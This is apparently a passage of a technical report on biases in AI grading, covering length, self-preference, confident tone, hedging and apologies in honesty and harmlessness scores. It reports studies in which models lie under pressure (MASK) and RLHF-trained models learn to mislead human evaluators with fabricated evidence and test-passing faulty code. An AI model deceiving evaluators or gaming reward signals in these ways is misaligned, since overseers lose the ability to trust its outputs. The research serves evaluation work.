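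This audit used existing answers, unedited, so its correlations cannot isolate the effect of length. If longer answers were more complete but also rambled more, the two effects on scores could cancel out.

The values are also surprisingly small. All 21 lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103, but with 2,391 pairs the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, so chance alone would usually scatter them more widely. The way the calculation combined the two presentation orders is worth checking, because swapping the lengths but not the verdicts would hide a real effect.

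Experiments that add text without adding information test length bias more clearly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list's items to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each wrongly preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same generic padding to different answers. Its length-bias measure was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Stronger graders seem to resist padding better, but they don't ignore it completely.

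Walsh and Ivan's essay scorer was more resistant. Restating the scenario from the question made answers 77% longer but changed the average score by only 0.01 standard deviations. Adding a sentence that named the skill under assessment also had almost no effect. Unlike a grader that gives one overall verdict, the scorer gives credit only for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, so extra words have no obvious way to raise the score. This probably explains part of its resistance.

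In their experiment, adding a stock sentence that promised a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach did raise the average score, from 3.11 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. The sentence is not pure padding, because it expresses a relevant attitude. But a student could memorise it and use it in every answer, which would make it weak evidence of any skill.

Other studies expanded or rewrote the whole answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five graders on expanded answers. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer versions, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter versions at −0.12. All five graders could recognise missing content, choosing complete answers over truncated ones in at least 88% of cases.

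It is hard to lengthen an answer without changing its content. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, but says only that people "may" benefit. A user could reasonably prefer the wordy version for its practical advice or the short one for its clarity, so a preference for the wordy version is not clear evidence of bias.

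| Study | What differed | New content? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Existing answers of different lengths | Varied by pair | Correlation below 0.011 for all 21 graders |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reworded copy of a list | No | Failure rate from 8.7% to 91.3% |
| *When the Judge Changes* | Generic padding | No | Bias from about 0.13 to 0.547 |
| Walsh and Ivan | Restated scenario | No | Change of 0.01 standard deviations |
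| Walsh and Ivan | Stock sentence | A little | Increase of 0.16 standard deviations |
| Soumik | Expanded answer | Possibly | Bias from −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Wordier rewrite | Sometimes | Models chose it in 60.1% of pairs |

The results in the last column are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the studies. Even two reversal rates are comparable only if the paired answers were equally close in quality in both studies. Suppose that lengthening an answer raises its score by an undeserved 0.3 points. If an evaluator lengthens the losing answer in each pair and has the pair graded again, the verdict reverses whenever the original gap was smaller than 0.3 points. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, 12% of the verdicts reverse. With the same bias but a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 45% reverse because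 more of the pairs are close.

The correct labels in a test set can also hide or exaggerate a length bias. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, controls for length by ensuring that correct answers are no longer than incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues found that this created a bias toward short answers, with the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs. A grader that simply preferred shorter answers would therefore beat chance on that benchmark.

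The findings on length therefore conflict less than they seem to. Many graders now resist obvious padding, but some still favour expanded answers, and a correlation between length and grader preference across unedited answers can't show whether length caused the preference. Graders that resist padding may still favour formatting. Soumik found style effects from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while the effect of presentation order was at most 0.04.

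### Self-preference and familiar style

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to choose its own answers more often than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may be the better one, in which case choosing it is correct.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

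Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good rival. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which this happened. As a baseline, the model also judged pairs in which both answers came from other models. The researchers designated one answer in each of these pairs as the target and calculated the share $\rho_{\text{null}}$ in which the model picked the target both times. The self-preference score is

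$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Eight models had clearly positive scores, nine had clearly negative scores and three were close to zero. These five models cover the range:

| Model | Picked own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
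| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Seven of the 20 models were poor graders. When the scores of two answers differed by at least 2.5 points, these seven picked the better one less than 80% of the time, and four of them were near chance. The other 13 were better at recognising the better answer, but most were not neutral. Six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured their rivals' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

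Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for style, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition counts each pair of rival answers twice, with each answer as the target once. If the model picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two counts is a hit. If its pick changes with the order, neither is. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the model is consistent, whatever style it favors.

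Suppose a grader always picks the longer answer, and its own answers are always longer than those of equally good models. It would pick its own answer every time, so $\rho = 1$. It would be perfectly consistent on other pairs, so $\rho_{\text{null}} = 0.5$. Its self-preference score would be +0.5, higher than that of any model in the study, even though it would pick another model's answer just as often if that answer were longer. The score measures how often a grader picks its own answers, but not whether it picks them because it recognises them or because they have features it favours in any answer.

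One popular explanation for self-preference is familiarity. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a language model gives higher ratings to text it finds more predictable, and its own writing is among the most predictable text it can encounter. A model could then favour its own answers without recognising them. But familiarity alone would lead every model to do this, and nine of the 20 did the opposite. Either familiarity has little effect on those models, or other preferences outweigh it.

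Errors in the quality scores are another possible reason for the negative results. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts agreed with the method's classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. If the scoring models overrate a certain style, an answer in that style will be worse than the answers scored as its equals, and a model that rejects its own answer in such a pair may be right.

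*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also corrected for quality, using trusted "gold" judgments. All the models it tested showed some self-preference, but larger models showed less. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's self-preference and the quality of its answers. These findings can both be true because *Beyond the Surface* included a comparison of different sizes of the same model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues mostly compared models from different developers, which differ in many ways besides capability.

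Because models in the same family share a style, a grader might also favour their answers almost as much as its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two effects. In a small experiment, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that graders only slightly favoured stories from their own family.

Familiar style is a plausible cause of some self-preference, but none of these studies shows how much. A more direct test would rewrite a rival's answer in the grader's usual style, and the grader's answer in the rival's, without changing the content of either. If the grader then preferred the rival's answer, familiarity or taste would explain the preference. If it still preferred its own, the cause would have to be something else, such as shared factual mistakes.

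### When the grade becomes a target

Irrelevant variance matters more once developers train a model to get high scores. This training often begins with people choosing between answers. *A Long Way to Go*, an early study of length in preference training by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, found that response length correlated with the preferred answers in such data (cited in Bharadwaj et al.).

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These imbalances are modest, and the chosen answers may have been better for other reasons. The training data records only which answer won, so a reward model can't easily separate those reasons from the effect of the list or jargon.

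The reward models tended to choose answers with these exaggerated features, while people had a slight tendency to avoid them. Across the five kinds of edited answers, the presence of the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

A simple calculation shows what happens when a developer optimises for such a score. Take the example from the first section, in which the construct contributes 50 to the variance of scores, irrelevant features 30 and random error 20. Suppose that a model writes 16 responses to each question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If all three parts are independent and follow normal distributions, the winning score will be 17.7 points above average. The three parts contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances:

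| Source | Share of variance | Gain from choosing the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | 50% | 8.8 |
| Irrelevant features | 30% | 5.3 |
| Random error | 20% | 3.5 |

If the developer grades the chosen responses again with the same grader, the lucky errors disappear and the measured gain falls to 14.1 points. But 5.3 of those points still come from irrelevant features, so the measured gain overstates the real improvement of 8.8 points by 60%. Choosing with a perfect grader would have improved the construct by 12.5 points.

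Training can make the problem worse than this calculation suggests. Choosing among 16 responses is limited to the differences that already exist between them, but training can change the responses themselves. Teaching a model to add bullet points is usually much easier than teaching it to reason better, so even a small reward for formatting can have a large effect on what the model writes.

A public leaderboard can create the same incentive without a reward model. If visitors tend to vote for well-formatted answers, a developer can climb the ranking by improving the formatting. This is one reason the operators of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models, have worked to separate style from substance in its rankings.

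Self-preference can also spread through training. Developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. If the model that wrote the text, or a related model, later grades the new model, it may reward the style the new model learned from that text. Tech Times calls this "preference leakage" and notes that outsiders can rarely detect it because most developers don't disclose their training data.

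Developers can try to retrain the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the losing answer to exaggerate that feature. They then trained the reward models on these pairs, so that the feature appeared more often in losing answers. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

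The improvement was uneven across features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training them against these features moved them further from human preferences. The retrained models may now penalise lists that help readers. The larger disagreement on flattery may be an improvement, because an answer can please a user by agreeing with a mistaken opinion and still be less helpful.

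## Honesty scores: confidence, hedging and fluent error

Evaluators of honesty need to distinguish it from accuracy and calibration. An answer is honest if it matches what the system believes, and accurate if it matches the facts. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which evaluators can judge only over many answers.

Saturn has more known moons than any other planet, but suppose a model believes that Jupiter does. The model is honest but inaccurate if it answers "Jupiter", and accurate but dishonest if it answers "Saturn" only because the user seems to want that answer. An evaluator who scores honesty only by checking the answers against an astronomy reference will rate the first answer dishonest and the second honest.

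Calibration is closer to honesty, because a model that says "definitely" on weak grounds misleads people about how far to trust it. But a model can be miscalibrated without being dishonest, if it judges badly and sincerely reports a confidence that is too high.

### How MASK scores honesty apart from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (introduced above for its finding that larger models were more accurate but not more honest) separates the two by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. It has 1,500 examples, each centred on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Scoring takes four steps:

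1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, for instance because the truth would spoil the press statement it has to write.
2. The evaluator asks the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A model grader reads each response and records which version of the proposition it asserts, if any.
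4. A program compares the results. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the known answer is an inaccuracy.

The grader therefore never decides whether a response is honest. The researchers considered having it compare statements with beliefs directly, but found this unreliable. They instructed it to treat "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite claim, but "some people say" as no claim at all. This narrow task leaves less room for the grader's taste in prose, though it doesn't remove error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, phrasing the question to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

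The headline score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie. It gives full credit for evading the question, and also for having no consistent belief to contradict. This produces some odd rankings:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Headline score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
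| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied less often than any other model tested, but it also told the truth less often than almost any other. Most of its honesty score comes from the 73% of examples in which it did neither. The negative correlation between training compute and honesty weakened when the researchers left out examples on which a model had no belief. It disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The evidence that scale makes models less honest is therefore weaker than the headline correlation suggests, but the evidence that honesty and accuracy differ still holds. Evaluators should report the honest, lying and evasive shares of MASK results separately.

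MASK also tests for lies about only one proposition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an example in which the proposition is whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building. A model can be truthful about that and still lie about something else in the same response. A model grader that read whole transcripts often found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. The critics concede that this matters less when researchers use MASK to compare models, as its developers did. But that holds only if the models tell the uncounted lies at similar rates.

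Later users have sometimes changed the grader. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini to save money and time, so its scores may differ from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the models under test.

The benchmark measures how readily a model lies in situations like these, not how well it could deceive if it tried. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of MASK on 12 newer models and compared the results with how often each model won a social-deduction game as the imposter, who must deceive to win. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but still won about as often as the average model. Twelve models are too few to establish a pattern, and lying in a game whose rules call for it is arguably not dishonest.

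MASK doesn't measure degrees of confidence. It can't distinguish a model that says "Jupiter, I think" from one that says "Jupiter, without question", as long as the grader counts both as asserting Jupiter. An honesty evaluation that includes stated certainty has to measure it another way, and graders' reactions to tone then become a problem.

### Confident wording and human graders

People are more likely to overlook a mistake when the writer sounds sure. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with five language models that summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to be cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive, or gave no direction on tone. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained various kinds of error, and were told to check Wikipedia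 or Google for factual errors. The researchers checked a subset of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Responses in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers' reports would have concluded that an authoritative tone makes a model more accurate.

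The size of the effect is uncertain. The 300 responses covered five styles (two others varied the complexity of the language), so each of the researchers' error rates comes from at most about 60 responses, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. As well as differing in tone, the cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims that could be wrong. The evidence that crowdworkers missed errors in assertive text is stronger than the evidence that the true error rates differed.

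A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better responses may also sound more assured. Factual errors also lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it much more for attempting an answer than for getting it right.

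Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined length and hedging more directly. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main comparison, 179 people judged explanations with three lengths and three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The shortest explanations gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

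Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability was measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of them lacked the expertise to check the extra text, so the result may not apply to experts.

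People trusted an answer less when the model said it was unsure. Whether this helped them depended on whether the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured that confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which distinguished right from wrong answers with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When they kept only the judgments where the explanation's wording had matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. This analysis simulated appropriate hedging from existing data rather than testing a model that hedged appropriately, and people's own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

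In a more recent study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received wrong AI advice said "I don't know" less often and made more mistakes, yet felt more confident. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more often. The participants were answering questions, not grading, but raters paid per response might be affected in the same way.

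### Did preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

If graders miss confident errors, a model trained on their preferences might learn to make them more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens without anyone intending it. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard kind of training with a reward model.

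The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

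Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Reward during training | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
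| Reading | Model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their fabricated evidence was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

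Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce part of the study, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on the cause. They inspected the code and found that training cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Because the model under training usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasiveness.

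Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern of rising reward with flat or falling accuracy disappeared. The pattern was also absent when they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup besides the missing text.

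Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the cuts affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions, so the objection is weaker there. Wen and colleagues' observation that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the claim that ordinary preference training was responsible has lost much of its support. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is.

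Grading an argument without access to the evidence introduces construct-irrelevant variance. However capable the grader is, it can't determine whether the argument is correct, so its scores will depend on how the argument sounds. The same thing happens when an evaluator asks a model to grade a summary's honesty without showing it the original document.

### How model graders treat hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether statements of certainty or doubt affect how model graders judge correctness. Its question-answering part uses 2,000 model answers that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added common phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident that" to the answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural. The graders also received a reference answer, so they could judge correctness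 without relying on their own knowledge.

The table shows how often five graders accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

| Grader | Plain wording | With added confidence | With added doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

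Expressions of doubt harmed grading the most, but their effect varied widely between graders. GPT-4o was generally better than GPT-4 Turbo at grading plain answers, yet hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers by 19 points and slightly raised GPT-4 Turbo's. When the correct answers came from another system, GPT-4o's acceptance fell by only 6.6 points.

Hedges also made most graders more likely to reject *wrong* answers. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers in plain wording and 87.2% with added doubt. On a test set of mostly wrong answers, this bias would therefore look like an improvement. An evaluator has to report results for right and wrong answers separately to see that the grader has only become harsher.

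In the part of EMBER that asks graders to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, GPT-4o was more robust. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% when only the correct response had a hedge. But with Llama 3 70B as the grader, hedging could reverse a comparison between systems. GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses alone.

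Human graders showed almost no such bias. Nine people judged 100 of the question-answering items, three for each style, and were right 87.3% of the time with plain wording and 87.0% with added doubt. This seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' results, but EMBER's human graders could compare each short answer with a reference, while Hosking's crowdworkers had to find errors in longer texts by searching for the facts. People may rely on tone mainly when checking is hard. If so, giving human graders a reference answer could help more than telling them to ignore style.

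EMBER's graders are old, but newer graders have the same problem. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested model graders on job interviews, and every grader scored confident answers above hedged ones, with averages of 3.276 and 2.610. Three methods of reducing the gap helped overall, though some graders kept their bias or became more biased. An employer might have a legitimate reason to value a confident manner, so part of this gap could be relevant to hiring, but it would be hard to defend in an honesty score.

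*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases, including a preference for assertive language, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of them. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) tried to reduce a set of biases that included confidence. Its test for confidence bias pairs a wrong answer in definitive language ("It is definitively established that...") with a correct one in uncertain language ("It is possible that...").

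### One question answered four ways

The graders described so far differ in what they reward, and a single question can show how much that matters. A user asks which planet has the most known moons. Some doubt is reasonable, because astronomers keep finding more, and Jupiter briefly took the lead in 2023. The model could give any of these answers:

- "Definitely Saturn."
- "Probably Saturn, but I'm not sure."
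- "Probably Jupiter, but I'm not sure."
- "Definitely Jupiter."

An accuracy grader gives 1 point for Saturn and 0 for Jupiter. A calibration grader treats "definitely" as 95% confidence and "probably" as 60%, and penalizes each answer by the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. In the order listed, the four answers get penalties of 0.0025, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.9025.

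A style-swayed grader gives 1 point for the right planet plus a bonus for sounding sure. With a bonus of 0.5, the scores are 1.5, 1, 0 and 0.5. With a bonus of 1.5, they are 2.5, 1, 0 and 1.5. The four graders then rank the answers as follows:

| Answer | Accuracy grader | Calibration grader | Mildly style-swayed grader | Strongly style-swayed grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely Saturn | Joint 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
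| Probably Saturn | Joint 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Probably Jupiter | Joint 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Definitely Jupiter | Joint 3rd | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |

All four graders give good scores to confident correct answers, so an evaluator can't detect style bias using questions the model answers confidently and correctly. The graders differ when the model is unsure or wrong. The two that are swayed by style prefer a confident error to a hedged one, although the confident error is more misleading.

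The table also shows a limit of the test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, which compares answers like "Probably Saturn" and "Definitely Jupiter". Only the strongly swayed grader gets that pair wrong. The mildly swayed grader passes because it still gives correctness more weight than confidence. Scoring two wrong answers that differ only in confidence would expose the smaller bias too. This works best when each answer is scored individually, since a grader forced to pick between equally wrong answers may choose based on tone.

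None of these graders measures honesty, because none has access to the model's beliefs. If the model assigns Saturn a 60% probability, "Probably Saturn" is the honest answer and "Definitely Saturn" overstates the model's confidence, yet the calibration grader ranks "Definitely Saturn" first. If the model instead assigns Jupiter 60%, the honest answer is "Probably Jupiter", which is wrong, and the calibration grader ranks it third, behind two true answers that contradict the model's belief. A calibration grader can reward an overconfident answer that happens to be right on one question, but over many questions it will penalise overconfidence, because the overconfident answers will often be wrong.

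### Warranted doubt and empty caution

An honesty grader that marks down every hedge penalises honesty, because some hedges reflect real doubt. Training on its scores would teach a model to hide its uncertainty. A grader may also give an answer the same score with or without a warranted hedge, in which case training doesn't reward the model for keeping it.

Rewarding hedges across the board creates the opposite problem. A model could then earn a high score by adding "I'm not sure" to everything, including answers it has every reason to trust. Even a good calibration score doesn't rule this out. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 easy ones it is right 95% of the time, and on 50 hard ones 55% of the time, so it is right 75% of the time overall. It could state its confidence in either of two ways:

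| Policy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 95% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.77 |
| Says 75% on every question | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

Both policies are perfectly calibrated, but under the second, the user can't tell from the model's confidence which answers to check. The AUC reflects this by falling to chance level, with ties counted as half. An evaluator should therefore report calibration together with a measure of whether the model is more confident when it is right. The Brier score reflects both, but it also improves when the model knows more, as explained earlier.

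An evaluator has to turn expressions of confidence into numbers to calculate any of these figures, but models don't use those expressions consistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models had trouble distinguishing between phrases of certainty and doubt, and did not rank them the same way across datasets. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared such phrases with the models' internal confidence. The confidence behind a phrase varied with the subject and difficulty of the questions, but models kept the phrases in roughly the same order across tasks. Each phrase had a more stable meaning in larger models, but the phrases were no easier to tell apart.

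A fixed conversion, such as the 60% for "probably" in the example above, can therefore misrepresent what a model means. A safer method is to take each kind of question separately, collect the answers in which a model uses a given phrase, and count how many are correct. If answers with "I'm not sure" are right as often as answers without it, the phrase is a habit of style for that model on those questions, and a grader has no reason to reward it as honesty.

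## Harmlessness scores: apologies, refusals and tone

Stock apologies can mislead harmlessness graders, much as stock hedges can mislead honesty graders. Models often apologise when they decline a dangerous request, so apologies are more common in safe responses than in unsafe ones, and a grader that judges by the apology alone will often be right.

### How refusal wording can stand in for safety

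Suppose people have labelled 100 responses as safe and 100 as unsafe, and 80 of the safe responses and 10 of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A grader that labels a response safe if it contains an apology, and unsafe otherwise, will match the human label for 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 responses, or 85%. Many evaluators would accept that as validation, although the grader doesn't test whether a response could hurt anyone. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives a similar example.

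The other 30 responses, 20 safe ones without an apology and 10 unsafe ones with one, show the difference between the graders. A grader that judges content should get most of them right, while the apology-based grader gets all of them wrong. An evaluator who reports only the overall agreement rate will miss this. That rate can also fall sharply when the models under test change. If a new model declines dangerous requests without apologising, the apology-based grader will mark its refusals as unsafe.

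Some evaluators deliberately include refusal wording in the measure. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure that starts with a keyword search. A very short response with a refusal phrase counts as a refusal, and a substantial response without one counts as compliance. A model grader reads only the mixed cases. This takes little compute and is probably accurate for blunt refusals, but it would count a long refusal in unusual words as compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7 million prompt-response pairs, used model graders throughout because simple rules are unreliable for soft refusals and partial help.

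A model grader can have the same weakness if its rubric describes refusals by their wording. The rubric in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes them this way, with typical phrases as examples. *PowerBench* (2026) instead counts a response as a refusal unless it gives significant help towards the goal of the request, regardless of any caveats. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, likewise counts a response as harmful if it meaningfully facilitates harm, even if it includes a disclaimer.

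Evaluators also disagree about how to score incoherent responses. *AfriGuard* gives no credit for safety to a response that avoids harm only because it is incoherent, whereas *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructed its graders to treat incoherent answers as safe. Gibberish hurts nobody, so the second rule is reasonable if the construct is the harm a response can do, but it is a poor choice if the construct is a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Incoherence is poor evidence of that tendency, just as a phone agent's failure to act is poor evidence of caution. The graders' majority verdicts agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, but that agreement doesn't show which construct the score should measure.

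Graders also confuse tone with safety outside controlled experiments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test that used a Telugu prompt requesting instructions for a deepfake advertising campaign featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave a step-by-step procedure, followed by a short section on ethics. The model grader accepted the response, citing the ethics section.

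### Eleven graders and five surface features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how strongly such wording affects model graders. Human safety specialists wrote 576 prompts, and five language models generated 2,303 pairs of responses to them. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest concerned sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Eleven model graders from five developers judged which response in each pair was safer, or declared a tie.

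The researchers varied five features that they considered irrelevant to safety:

- an apology at the start of the response
- a reference to a made-up authority
- a closing offer of further help
- a wordier phrasing with the same meaning
- the order in which the grader saw the two responses.

They used two tests. In the tie test, the grader compared a response with a copy that differed only in the added feature, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage that the original won. A grader that always declares a tie scores zero, and one that always chooses the altered copy scores 100.

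The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation. The grader compared responses from two models, and the researchers calculated how often each model won. They then added the feature to every response from one model and measured how many percentage points its win rate changed. They repeated this with the other model and averaged the results.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Position, win-rate test | Wordiness, win-rate test |
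|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −15 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 | −23 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 | +4 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | −16 | 0 |
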